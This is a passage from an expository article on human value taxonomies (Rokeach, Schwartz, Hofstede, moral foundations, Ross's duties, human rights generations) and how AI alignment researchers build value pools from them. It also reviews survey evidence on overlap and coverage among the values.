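# Human value taxonomies in AI alignment, and how a shared pool of values is built from them

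## Human value taxonomies and why AI alignment borrows them

A human value taxonomy is a list of what people consider important, usually with a few broad categories that contain narrower ones. Psychologists built most of the well-known examples in the twentieth century to compare people or societies, while philosophers and lawyers drew up lists of duties and rights for other purposes. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, borrow these lists as inventories of the perspectives from which a language model might answer a question.

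AI developers borrow human value taxonomies as a practical shortcut. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should tell her sister about a genetic test result that also bears on the sister's health. A person who puts family first will advise one thing, a person who prizes independence may advise another, and someone devout might disagree with both, and no fact settles the question. A developer who wants the model to represent several of these perspectives has to know which ones exist, but can't work them out by hand for every question users ask. A taxonomy provides a ready-made list of values to start from.

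Ordinary training does not supply a taxonomy of human values. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way to train a model on people's judgements, raters first compare pairs of answers. A second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers. If 60 raters in 100 prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B, A gets the higher score, and the training favours A for everybody. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this procedure treats variation among people as noise, when it is information worth keeping. They also report early evidence that standard alignment training narrows the spread of a model's answers. They outline an alternative, pluralistic alignment, in which a model represents several value perspectives instead of one averaged preference.

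Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a sizeable part of the population would agree with it. Asked about the sister, the model presents the case for telling her and the case for keeping quiet. A steerable model answers faithfully from a requested perspective, so if asked for a Confucian view of the sister's case, it gives one without reverting to its default. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70 per cent of Danes would tell the sister, about 70 of every 100 sampled answers recommend telling her.

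Of these modes, only the steerable one strictly needs a list of values. Its formal definition includes a set of attributes to which the model can be steered, and someone has to fill that set. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural alignment and personalisation to a single user as steering of this kind. For the Overton mode, Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population on each question, grouping the replies into clusters, and keeping the clusters with enough support. Nobody can run a poll for every query, so a developer can instead take a list of values and work out which answer each one supports. The distributional mode needs only the population's answers. When no poll exists, a value list helps, but the developer also has to decide how much of the population stands behind each value.

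The shortcut has drawbacks, which Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody must decide which attributes are acceptable, and that choice can be arbitrary. Attributes that are too broad reduce people to stereotypes. If the range of answers treated as reasonable is badly chosen, the result is false balance, where a fringe view is presented as equal to a well-supported one. Borrowing a list from psychology leaves these decisions to whoever wrote the list, often decades ago and for another purpose.

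### What counts as a value

Most of this research relies on a definition from Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) names five features of values on which earlier writers broadly agreed. A value is a belief, it concerns desirable end states or ways of behaving, it applies beyond any specific situation, it guides how people choose or judge actions, persons and events, and it is ranked against the same person's other values. By this definition, Schwartz counts security and independence as values, but not thirst or a liking for blue ties.

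A preference is narrower than a value because it ranks particular options, such as one answer over another. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *VALUEFLOW* that preferences shift with context, whereas values explain why a person makes the choices they do. The difference matters because people can have the same preference for different reasons. For example, two raters might both favour the more detailed of two medical answers, one because she wants to decide for herself and the other because he wants to avoid every risk. If the next question is whether to try a promising but unproven treatment, they may well disagree, and no one could have predicted that from their first ratings.

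Values also differ from norms, which are a group's rules about specific kinds of act, such as the rule against reading other people's letters. Groups derive norms from their values, and *Values* (2015), an overview of the psychological research, describes norms as guidelines for doing the "right" thing. In *Basic Human Values*, a general introduction to his theory, Schwartz distinguishes values from norms and from attitudes (judgements of one particular object) in two ways. Values are abstract, whereas norms and attitudes usually refer to specific actions, objects or situations, and values form a ranked order that characterises the person who holds them. The philosopher Steffen Steinert explains in *Psychology and Value* (2023) that personality traits describe what someone is like, whereas values describe what they find desirable, and that people justify their actions by their values but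 hardly ever by their traits.

Values are useful because they are abstract, but this also makes them hard to interpret and measure. Steinert, citing the psychologist Gregory Maio, notes that two people can both endorse loyalty and still disagree about what it requires in a given case. A language model told to represent "loyalty" therefore has to use one interpretation of the word. Researchers can record a preference when someone clicks on an answer, but they have to infer a value from what people do or how they fill in a questionnaire.

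### Pools, coverage and overlap

A taxonomy is a theory of what people value. A value pool is the set of values a system can draw on when it answers, which a developer builds from one or more taxonomies. A developer could, for example, use Schwartz's ten values alone as the pool. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) draws its pool from five groups of sources, including Schwartz's ten values. It describes the pool as extensible, meaning that a developer can add a value, such as filial piety, without retraining the language model. Most values have no bearing on most questions, so a pool usually comes with a value selection step, which picks the few that are relevant to the query.

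Coverage is the extent to which the pool can express what people value. A pool that held only the moral foundations, which concern right and wrong, would have no entry for someone's wish to lead an exciting life. Coverage is easily confused with the value coverage score, a benchmark measure of how many values on a reference list one answer reflects. An answer can score well even if the pool behind it has large gaps, as long as the reference list has the same gaps.

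Two entries in a pool overlap when they name the same or nearly the same consideration. If a pool contains both Schwartz's benevolence and the philosopher W. D. Ross's duty of beneficence, a question about helping a neighbour will call up both. If the system has room for six perspectives, kindness takes two of the places and another consideration is left out. If the system weighs perspectives by counting them, kindness also counts twice. Each list added to a pool improves coverage a little, but it also adds overlap unless all its entries are new.

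Researchers often measure that nearness with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The sentences "she kept her promise" and "she did what she had said she would do" get nearly the same numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for the same direction. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two texts are close, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries. A high cosine similarity suggests overlap but doesn't prove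 it, because texts on the same topic tend to get similar embeddings even when they disagree, as with "always obey your parents" and "never obey your parents", which share almost every word.

### Rokeach's thirty-six values

In 1973, the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach published the list of values that much of the later work is based on. He defined a value as an enduring belief that one mode of conduct or end state is preferable to its opposite. His list accordingly has eighteen terminal values, which are end states such as a world at peace, family security or salvation, and eighteen instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as being honest, obedient or imaginative. Respondents to the Rokeach Value Survey rank each set by its importance to them. Rokeach believed that everyone holds all thirty-six values and that people differ only in how they rank them.

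Rokeach had no theory from which to derive his list of values. According to Schwartz, he collected a very large number of value words from the literature, interviews with people in Michigan and the vocabulary of personality traits, then removed words until those left differed as much as possible in meaning and correlated as little as possible in people's answers. He was aiming for wide coverage with little overlap. He wrote that the final thirty-six values were meant to be reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable, but that nobody could yet claim they were.

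Schwartz later doubted that terminal and instrumental values differ in kind. "Helpful" is classed as an instrumental value, but anyone who rates it highly evidently sees helpfulness as an end worth fostering, and changing the adjective to a noun barely changes the meaning. He dropped the distinction from his own definition of values and referred to goals instead. Similar differences in wording can mislead someone building a shared pool of values, because "ambitious" on one list and "ambition" on another would look like two entries.

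R. Kelly Crace and Duane Brown later developed the Life Values Inventory, a questionnaire for counselling and career planning in which individuals rate fourteen values, including privacy, spirituality and scientific understanding.

### Schwartz's ten values and their circle

Schwartz set out to explain what types of values there are and why those types exist, a question Rokeach had left open. He argued that all people and societies have to cope with three requirements: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the conditions for coordinated social interaction, and the survival and smooth functioning of groups. To cope with these requirements together, people have to communicate about them, and they do so in terms of values. Each type of value corresponds to a goal that meets one or more of the requirements. Hedonism comes only from the needs of individuals as organisms. Conformity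 comes from the requirements of interaction and group survival, because neither works unless individuals restrain impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from the organism's need for mastery and the need for autonomy in dealing with other people.

The derivation yields ten values. In 2012, Schwartz and eleven co-authors divided the same range of values into nineteen. The table lists both sets, with the ten in their order around Schwartz's circle.

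| Value (1992) | Central goal | Division in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought: freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities. Action: freedom to determine what one does |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and sensuous gratification for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | Undivided |
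| Power | Status and prestige, control over people and resources | Dominance: control over people. Resources: control of material and social means. Face: a public image safe from humiliation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Personal: safety in one's immediate surroundings. Societal: stability of the wider society |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Rules: compliance with laws and obligations. Interpersonal: not upsetting or harming others |
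| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Tradition: keeping up cultural, family or religious customs. Humility: recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | Caring: devotion to the welfare of one's group. Dependability: being a member the group can rely on |
| Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and for nature | Concern: equality, justice and protection for everyone. Nature: preserving the environment. Tolerance: accepting people unlike oneself |

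Several of the ten values are similar, and Schwartz's overview explains how they differ. Conformity means submitting to people one meets often, such as parents or bosses, and adapting as their expectations change. Tradition means submitting to customs and religious ideas, whose expectations were set in the past. Benevolence and conformity both produce cooperative behaviour, but benevolent people cooperate from an inner motive and conformists do so to avoid trouble. Benevolence extends only to one's own circle, while universalism includes everybody. Achievement is about performing well in concrete dealings with others, and power is about holding a dominant position in the social system. These distinctions are real but fine, and even specialists sometimes confuse adjacent values. Steinert's summary, for example, gives hedonism the goal of excitement and novelty, which Schwartz assigns to stimulation.

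Schwartz's theory differs from a plain list of ten values because it claims that acting on one value has consequences for others. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because someone who pursues personal success will sometimes neglect people who need help, and tradition conflicts with stimulation because someone who follows inherited customs will pass up novelty. Benevolence and conformity are compatible because both lead to behaviour that one's close group approves of. Schwartz worked through the pairs in this way and arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides.

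Neighbouring values on the circle have something in common. Self-direction and stimulation share an interest in novelty and mastery, stimulation and hedonism share a desire for pleasant arousal, and hedonism and achievement share a focus on one's own satisfaction. Achievement and power both concern social superiority and esteem. Power and security both limit uncertainty by controlling relationships and resources. Security and conformity both protect order. Tradition sits just outside conformity on the same spoke because both subordinate the self to expectations that others impose. Conformity and tradition border benevolence, which shares their attachment to the close group. Benevolence and universalism both put others' welfare above selfish interests. Universalism and self-direction, the pair that completes the circle, share a reliance on one's own judgement and ease with human diversity.

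The values in the circle fall into four higher-order groups along two dimensions. One dimension runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. In a later restatement, Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere experience the conflict between the opposing groups on each dimension.

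The circle allows predictions that a list would not. If an opinion has its strongest positive correlation with one value and its strongest negative correlation with another, its correlations with the remaining eight should fall step by step from the first to the second in both directions around the circle. Schwartz gives an example from the 2002–03 European Social Survey, in which more than 35,000 people filled in a value scale and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with hedonism and universalism and negatively with conformity and tradition. The circle is also useful for choosing perspectives for a language model. Six values from one side would yield six answers that mostly agree, which a reader might mistake for consensus. Values from opposite sides are more likely to bring out a disagreement that people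 actually have.

Schwartz treats his ten values as parts of a continuum of motivations, like the colours on a colour wheel, with borders drawn for convenience. "Our theory-based partitioning of the space is arbitrary," he wrote in 1992, adding that a better one might replace it. His theory therefore expects neighbouring values to overlap, and the overlap is a problem only when somebody treats the ten labels as independent items.

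### The samples behind the ten and the nineteen

Schwartz tested the scheme with a survey of 56 specific values, each with a short explanatory phrase. Fifty-two of them represent the ten types, with more values for broader types, so universalism has eight and hedonism has two. He included the other four to test whether spirituality forms an eleventh type, but rejected it because it did not appear reliably across cultures. Respondents rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives on a nine-point scale that includes 7 (of supreme importance), 0 (not important), and −1 (opposed to my values).

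Schwartz had people rate values instead of ranking them as Rokeach did, which also made the pool easier to extend. Researchers can add values to a rating survey without changing the scores of the core items, whereas adding a value to a ranking moves every value below it. Schwartz encouraged colleagues to add values they thought were missing for their own cultures. Rating also lets people mark a value as one they reject, which a ranking cannot record, and give the same score to values they hold equally dear.

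Schwartz set out the theory in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), a chapter that drew on data from 20 countries. By 1994 he had 97 samples from 44 countries on every inhabited continent, collected between 1988 and 1993, with 25,863 respondents. Of these samples, 41 were of schoolteachers, 42 of university students, 12 of adults in mixed occupations and two of adolescents. Schwartz mapped the ratings from each sample so that values with similar patterns of answers lay close together, and in most samples the expected circle appeared, at least approximately. In a later overview, he put the number of nations at 67.

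Those are large numbers for psychology, and far broader than the usual Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) samples that most psychological findings come from. Their reach is still limited, because teachers and students are literate and have spent years in schools, which differ less between countries than villages do. Schwartz himself restricts the test to contemporary literate cultures.

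The nineteen values rest on two bodies of data, one much broader than the other. To decide which of the ten earlier values to split, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, checked whether each value's definition contained more than one idea. They then looked for these possible parts in older data, which comprised maps from 344 samples in 83 countries and four earlier studies of which survey items group together. Stimulation, for example, might have split into excitement, novelty and challenge, but its items grouped together, so it remained one value. Self-direction split clearly into thought and action. They identified humility because some items under tradition had nothing to do with its definition, and face because concern for one's public image lies between power and security.

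To test the nineteen values, the same team wrote a new questionnaire with three short portraits per value, 57 in all, and asked respondents how similar each portrayed person was to themselves. In 2010 they surveyed 15 samples in ten countries. Six of these were Germany, Switzerland, Italy, Portugal, Poland and Finland, and the other four were Turkey, Israel, the United States and New Zealand. Of the 6,059 respondents, 3,909 were university students. The researchers recruited whoever was available, in lecture halls and cafeterias or through e-mail lists. They considered this sufficient because they did not intend to compare the countries' priorities. No samples came from Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, South Asia or East Asia, so the first test of the finer list was much narrower than that of the coarser one.

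The finer list of nineteen values is more precise than the older list of ten. Schwartz and colleagues cite research in Italy, Spain and Germany on how people judge the consequences of immigration. In all three countries, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted a negative view, while concern for one's own safety did not predict people's views, although the older list put both under "security". A model asked only to answer from "security" could therefore answer either way on immigration. The two lists are compatible because neighbouring values among the nineteen combine into the ten, or into the four higher-order groups, so anyone who borrows from Schwartz also has to choose a level of detail.

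Language model researchers borrow more readily from Schwartz than from anyone else. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) describes his framework as a common basis for empirical value research and lists Rokeach, Hofstede and the moral foundations among its complements. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses his circle of values as its main framework and adds the moral foundations to widen the range of meanings. Schwartz claims that virtually every item on earlier lists from various cultures, including Rokeach's and Hofstede's, fits into one of his ten types. If he is right, a pool built on those types already has wide coverage, which is a good reason to start with them, and adding Rokeach's values would mostly introduce duplicates.

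### Hofstede's dimensions describe countries

Between 1967 and 1973, while working at IBM, the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede collected answers from more than 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions, according to *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research Cultural Dimensions*. He derived four dimensions from these answers. Power distance is the degree to which people accept that power is distributed unequally. Individualism versus collectivism concerns how tightly people are bound into groups. Masculinity versus femininity contrasts competition and material success with modesty and care. Uncertainty avoidance is how uneasy people are about ambiguous situations. Hofstede added long-term orientation after a further international study, whose questionnaire originated in work with Chinese employees and managers, and indulgence versus restraint brought the total to six. According to EBSCO's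 *Hofstede's cultural dimensions theory*, each country gets a score from 0 to 100 on every dimension so that users can compare countries.

Those scores describe countries, and Hofstede warned against reading them as differences between individuals. He looked for questions on which countries' averages rise and fall together. Two questions can do that even if, within every country, people who agree with the first are no more likely than others to agree with the second. The pattern then exists only among countries, so it makes no sense to score an individual on it. Even where a pattern does hold for individuals, a country's average is a weak guide to any one of them. Steinert cites a study by Ronald Fischer and Schwartz that found more variation in values among individuals within societies than between societies.

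A developer who puts "power distance" into a pool beside "benevolence" therefore changes the term's meaning. An answer cannot have a national average, but it can express an attitude, perhaps "people should defer to those above them". The developer derives this attitude from Hofstede's label, without his data to support it. The attitude is also fairly close to what Schwartz calls conformity. The two-ended scales create another problem. If the pool includes only the name of the high end, such as individualism, then collectivism, at the other end of the scale, has no entry.

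The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, works at the same level. It places societies on two axes, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values.

### Moral foundations, duties and rights

Moral foundations theory again concerns individuals, but it covers only morality. Its proponents, of whom the psychologist Jonathan Haidt is the best known, hold that evolution gave people several distinct moral intuitions, which each culture develops into its own norms. The usual list has five, each named after a concern and its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Haidt added liberty and oppression in 2012, and in 2023 Mohammad Atari and colleagues divided fairness into equality and proportionality, as Kim and colleagues recount. Haidt and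 Craig Joseph drew up the original set by comparing accounts of morality from anthropology, psychology and the study of primates. These included early work by Schwartz, which explains some of the overlap between the two lists. A questionnaire measures how far a person endorses each foundation, and researchers have linked the resulting profiles to political ideology. The theory describes how people judge, so it can record that many people feel disgust at an act while leaving open whether the act is wrong.

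Ross, a British philosopher, asked that further question. His seven duties are fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, non-maleficence (not harming others) and self-improvement. Kim and colleagues cite his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), but the list goes back to *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross derived it by reflecting on ordinary moral convictions rather than using a survey. He called the duties prima facie, meaning that each is binding unless a weightier one overrides it. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should do so unless they come across a road accident whose victims need help. Ross thought that no formula could fix the weights in advance and that they had to be judged case by case.

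The jurist Karel Vasak proposed the three generations of human rights in a UNESCO magazine in 1977, grouping rights by the order in which they gained recognition. The first generation is civil and political rights, such as free expression and due process. The second is social, economic and cultural rights, such as those to work, health care and education. The third is solidarity rights, such as those to development, a healthy environment and self-determination. The scheme doesn't fix the number of rights in each generation. It sorts claims that people can hold against states or the international community, and doesn't measure anything about individuals. The first two generations correspond to the two UN human rights covenants of 1966.

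Kim and colleagues call the lists of duties and rights deontic, meaning concerned with obligation and permission, and keep them separate from Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. The separation is useful when, for example, a man wonders whether to report his cousin's tax fraud. Schwartz's survey can measure how much weight he gives to loyalty, which falls under benevolence, compared with his other values. Hofstede's index can measure how collectivist his country is on average. Neither can determine whether he owes his cousin silence, which is the kind of question Ross's duties address. Ranking benevolence last among his values would not release him from a duty.

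In Schwartz's theory, each person also has their own order of importance among values, which holds across situations, while for Ross the order of duties depends on the situation and is the same for anyone in it. A duty or a right is therefore not strictly a value under Schwartz's definition. Developers who put values, duties and rights into one pool use "value" more loosely, to mean any consideration that an answer can argue from. This looser use is acceptable, but a mixed pool can contain a person's priority, a nation's average and a moral claim under nearly the same name, and comparing their wording will not distinguish them.

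| List | Where it came from | Entries | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach Value Survey (1973) | Value words from literature, interviews and trait terms, then pruned | 36 (18 terminal, 18 instrumental) | Persons |
| Basic values (1992) | Three requirements of human life; surveys in 20 countries, then 44 | 10, in four groups | Persons |
| Refined basic values (2012) | Finer division of the same circle; 15 samples in ten countries | 19 | Persons |
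| Hofstede's dimensions | Country averages from IBM staff, with later additions | 6 | Countries |
| Moral foundations | Comparison of earlier accounts of morality | 5, later 6 | Persons' moral judgements |
| Ross's duties | Reflection on ordinary moral convictions | 7 | What people owe |
| Generations of human rights | Grouping of rights by the order of their recognition | 3 categories | What people may claim |

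## What tests on people show about overlap and gaps

Schwartz expected neighbouring values on his circle to overlap, but he didn't say by how much. Psychologists can measure the overlap because hundreds of thousands of people have filled in his questionnaires. If two values are distinct, some people should care a great deal about one and little about the other. Discriminant validity is a questionnaire's ability to tell distinct things apart. Measurements of height and weight have it because, although tall people tend to be heavier, plenty of people are short and heavy. Two questionnaires that ranked everyone in the same order would lack it, even if one were labelled "conformity" and the other "tradition".

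### Three pairs that a large survey could not separate

Schwartz was measuring values with 40 short portraits of people, but there was no room for all 40 in the European Social Survey, which polls representative samples every two years. He cut them to 21, with two for each value except universalism, which got three. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, analysed the answers of 39,596 people in 20 countries by confirmatory factor analysis. This method treats each value as a hidden quantity that the answers reflect imperfectly, and estimates how strongly these quantities correlate after allowing for noise in the answers.

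In every country, at least two pairs of values were too closely linked to model separately. The team merged these pairs, leaving five to eight distinct values in each country. When it analysed all 20 countries together, it merged power with achievement, conformity with tradition, and universalism with benevolence, reducing the ten values to seven. Of the 61 mergers in the separate countries, 59 joined neighbours on the circle, which supports the order of the values even though several of them could not be separated.

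Knoppen and Saris (2009), in *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz’ Human Values Scale*, disputed the mergers. They list the overall correlations: .97 for conformity and tradition, .95 for universalism and benevolence, and .94 for power and achievement. The estimate for conformity and tradition exceeded 1 in ten of the 20 countries and reached 1.59 in one. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so such estimates suggest that the model doesn't fit the answers. Knoppen and Saris blamed the choice of portraits.

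Their British example shows how this can happen. The survey measured power with two portraits, one of a man who wants to be rich and one of a man who wants respect and obedience. Answers to these two correlated at only .305, whereas wanting to be rich correlated at .44 with wanting to be very successful, which is an achievement portrait. An answer's loading is how strongly it reflects the hidden value behind it. If the two power portraits reflect power equally well, each has a loading of √.305, or about .55. The achievement portraits correlated at .587, which gives loadings of roughly .75. The correlation between a power answer and an achievement answer should equal the two loadings multiplied by the correlation between the hidden values. The observed correlation was about .4, so the hidden values must correlate at .4 / (.55 × .75), or .97. Power and achievement come out nearly identical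 because the two power portraits correlate so weakly with each other.

Knoppen and Saris then used data from two groups of German students, 397 and 321 people, who had answered all 40 portraits. They estimated the correlations first using the survey's portraits, then using more similar portraits for power, tradition and universalism.

| Pair | 20 countries, survey's portraits | German students, survey's portraits | German students, replacement portraits |
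|---|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | .94 | .89 and .84 | .56 and .52 |
| Conformity and tradition | .97 | 1.0 and 1.0 | .53 and .52 |
| Universalism and benevolence | .95 | .71 and .68 | .60 and .56 |

Knoppen and Saris's argument is convincing for power. They replaced the portrait of a rich man with one of a man who likes to be the leader, which is closer to what "power" means, and the overlap shrank to an ordinary correlation. The other two pairs are harder to judge. The replacement portraits for universalism are both about treating people equally, and those for tradition are about modesty and being content with what one has. Knoppen and Saris concede that these measure equality and humility, which are only parts of the original values. Separating conformity from humility doesn't settle whether conformity and tradition can be told apart. With all eight of the original portraits,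 those two still correlated at .94, and the figure fell to about .70 only when the model counted two of the conformity portraits as tradition. The German students' answers never showed the near-identity between universalism and benevolence, so they can't explain why it appeared elsewhere.

Schwartz deliberately chose varied portraits so that each would capture a different part of a broad value. Similar portraits make values easier to tell apart but cover less of each one. Anyone who describes a value to a language model in a sentence or two faces the same trade-off. For example, a description of universalism that mentions only equality is easy to distinguish from benevolence but leaves out concern for nature.

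In *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, Knoppen and Saris (2009) then tested all ten values on the German students' answers and proposed fifteen narrower ones. Tradition and humility, which Schwartz had counted as one value, correlated at only about .3. They split self-direction into autonomy of thought and autonomy of action, and universalism into social equality and the preservation of nature. Hedonism needed no change. Schwartz discussed the labels with them, and a later revision of their critique is by Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz.

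### How the nineteen values respond

Schwartz and colleagues accepted much of this diagnosis when they drew up the list of nineteen values. They attributed the overlap to measuring each broad value with diverse questionnaire items, some of which inevitably touched on neighbouring values. A narrower value would need only similar items, and nineteen such values could still cover the whole circle.

The nineteen values were mostly distinct from one another. No two correlated above .80, and the average over all 171 pairs was .18 among people who answered on a six-point scale. However, the researchers had to drop nine of their 57 new portraits to get an acceptable fit, and the model fitted slightly less well among people who used an eleven-point scale, where 13 per cent of the data were missing. Humility and interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) shared a region on one of the two combined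 maps, though they correlated at only .58 and .31.

Schwartz had classified health as a security value, but in 45 per cent of 255 older samples it appeared elsewhere on the map of values. The team suggested that health may be a separate value whose meaning varies considerably between cultures. The list of nineteen values has no separate entry for health, so a pool copied from that list lacks one too.

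These correlations show which values people tend to hold together, but building a pool of values also requires knowing whether those values support different choices. People who want success also tend to want wealth, yet a scientist could have to choose between a famous laboratory for success and a better-paid job at an obscure firm for wealth. A survey researcher may lose little by merging the two values, but a developer who merges them loses one side of the scientist's dilemma. A high correlation is a good reason to check two entries for overlap, but the check has to compare the choices each entry supports.

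### Overlap between theories

Developers who combine several lists also need to know whether a second theory adds anything to the first. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, gave seven questionnaires to 271 psychology students at Cardiff University. Three measured Schwartz's nineteen values, Rokeach's thirty-six values and Hofstede's dimensions, respectively. A fourth came from the psychologist Valdiney Gouveia, whose functional theory sorts eighteen values into six groups. The *Study of Values* used Eduard Spranger's six types of person, such as the theoretical, the aesthetic and the religious. Ronald Inglehart's scale contrasted materialism (a concern with physical and material security) with postmaterialism (a concern with freedom and self-expression). In a test of social value orientation, students divided points between themselves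 and a stranger.

Four of the seven measures were excluded before the comparison. Two had low reliability as measured by Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when the items of a scale agree closely. Hofstede's scales reached at most .29 and those of the *Study of Values* at most .26. The two parts of Inglehart's scale correlated only weakly, and Rokeach's values were too interdependent for the analysis. Hofstede's result is unsurprising because his dimensions describe countries, but it is a reason not to use them to describe individuals.

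The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in three outcomes each remaining model explained, adjusting for the number of values in the model.

| Outcome, as students reported it | Schwartz's nineteen | Gouveia's six groups | Social value orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping others | 14% | 6% | Under 1% |
| Mental health | 16% | 3% (not significant) | Under 1% |
| Environmental behaviour | 23% | 8% | 2% |

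Adding Gouveia's values to Schwartz's brought no significant improvement for any of the three outcomes, while adding Schwartz's to Gouveia's helped with all three. This would be expected if Schwartz's list already contained most of Gouveia's values, and Schwartz had objected that Gouveia's theory was not distinct from his own. Gouveia's normative group (obedience, religiosity and tradition) correlated at .71 with Schwartz's tradition, and Gouveia's promotion group (power, prestige and success) correlated at .59 with dominance.

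The exact percentages deserve little weight because nearly all the students were young women at one British university, and because the best single predictor of environmental behaviour was the value of protecting nature, which is close to measuring the same thing twice. The more useful finding for a pool may be that Gouveia's suprapersonal group, which consists of beauty, knowledge and maturity, was an exception to the overlap. It correlated no higher than .37 with any of Schwartz's nineteen values. In a further analysis that kept only the values related to each outcome, it also helped to explain helping behaviour beyond what Schwartz's values could. Hanel and colleagues point out that Schwartz does not separate artistic from intellectual orientations, so his list has no separate entries for devotion to music and devotion to mathematics.

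Gilad Feldman examined how Schwartz's values relate to the moral foundations in *Personal Values and Moral Foundations* (2021). Broadly, care and fairness are associated with universalism and benevolence, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are associated with tradition, conformity and security. A developer who adds the foundations to Schwartz's values can therefore expect a good deal of overlap. Because the links are between groups of values rather than single entries, the developer can't remove that overlap by deleting one entry from each pair.

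### How far the circle holds

Schwartz claims that people everywhere organise their values in the same circle, and a recent large test supports him. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) collected answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, using a questionnaire on nineteen values in 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most. Almost all the values were distinguishable in every group, and across the groups their order around the circle matched the prediction perfectly. The samples came from every inhabited continent and included countries that the first test of the nineteen values had missed, such as India, Japan, Brazil and Ghana. For *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured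 all nineteen values consistently.

In the 2012 study, benevolence and universalism appeared in the reverse of their predicted order in practically all 15 samples. The 2022 paper lists the values in the order those samples showed. Revising a theory to fit the evidence is proper, but it makes the later perfect match less surprising. Coverage of the world was also still uneven. Sub-Saharan Africa contributed 890 people, from Ghana and South Africa, while Switzerland contributed 5,847.

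Much of the evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling, the technique behind Schwartz's maps of values. Factor analysis of the European data yielded seven values, but multidimensional scaling of the same data distinguished all ten in 15 of the 20 countries. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, cite earlier work showing that multidimensional scaling is biased towards finding circles. They used a stricter test, a mathematical model in which a value's correlations with the others must fall steadily around the circle until they reach its opposite, then rise again.

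They analysed 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, from 251,239 people in 65 countries. They sorted the tables into eight clusters with similar patterns and tested each cluster against the circle. Three clusters, with 151 of the tables, fitted well apart from small deviations. Two clusters, with 79 tables, clearly did not fit. In these, the values split into two groups, openness with self-enhancement and conservation with self-transcendence, which separated self-direction from universalism, its neighbour on the circle. The other three clusters gave mixed or uncertain results.

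One of the failing clusters was mostly Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey. The other was culturally mixed but contained seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa. Neither region nor questionnaire alone explains the failures, because other Eastern European samples came close to the circle, and so did a cluster made up largely of German-speaking and Nordic samples from the same survey. The tables came from older questionnaires designed to measure ten values, whereas Schwartz and Cieciuch used the questionnaire for nineteen values, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. On balance, the circle is a good first approximation in most places where researchers have looked, but a developer who relies on it to find opposing values should check it again for populations that researchers have hardly sampled.

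Even where the structure holds, countries' averages may not be comparable. Davidov and colleagues found that each portrait reflected the value it was meant to measure about equally strongly in all 20 countries, which suggests that people understood the portraits in much the same way. But people with the same underlying priority answered differently in different countries, so a higher national average could reflect how people there tend to answer rather than what they value. After relaxing the requirement of equal answers for five portraits, the team could compare Denmark with Spain, where people rated security .91 points higher on the six-point scale. Ranking all 20 countries on all seven values would still have been unsound. A developer who wants a model to match a population's spread of answers would need to make the same check before using such averages as weights.

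### What the lists leave out

Respondents can only rate what the questionnaire contains, so reproducing the circle in another country doesn't test whether the questionnaire leaves out any values. Researchers find gaps when they start from something other than that questionnaire.

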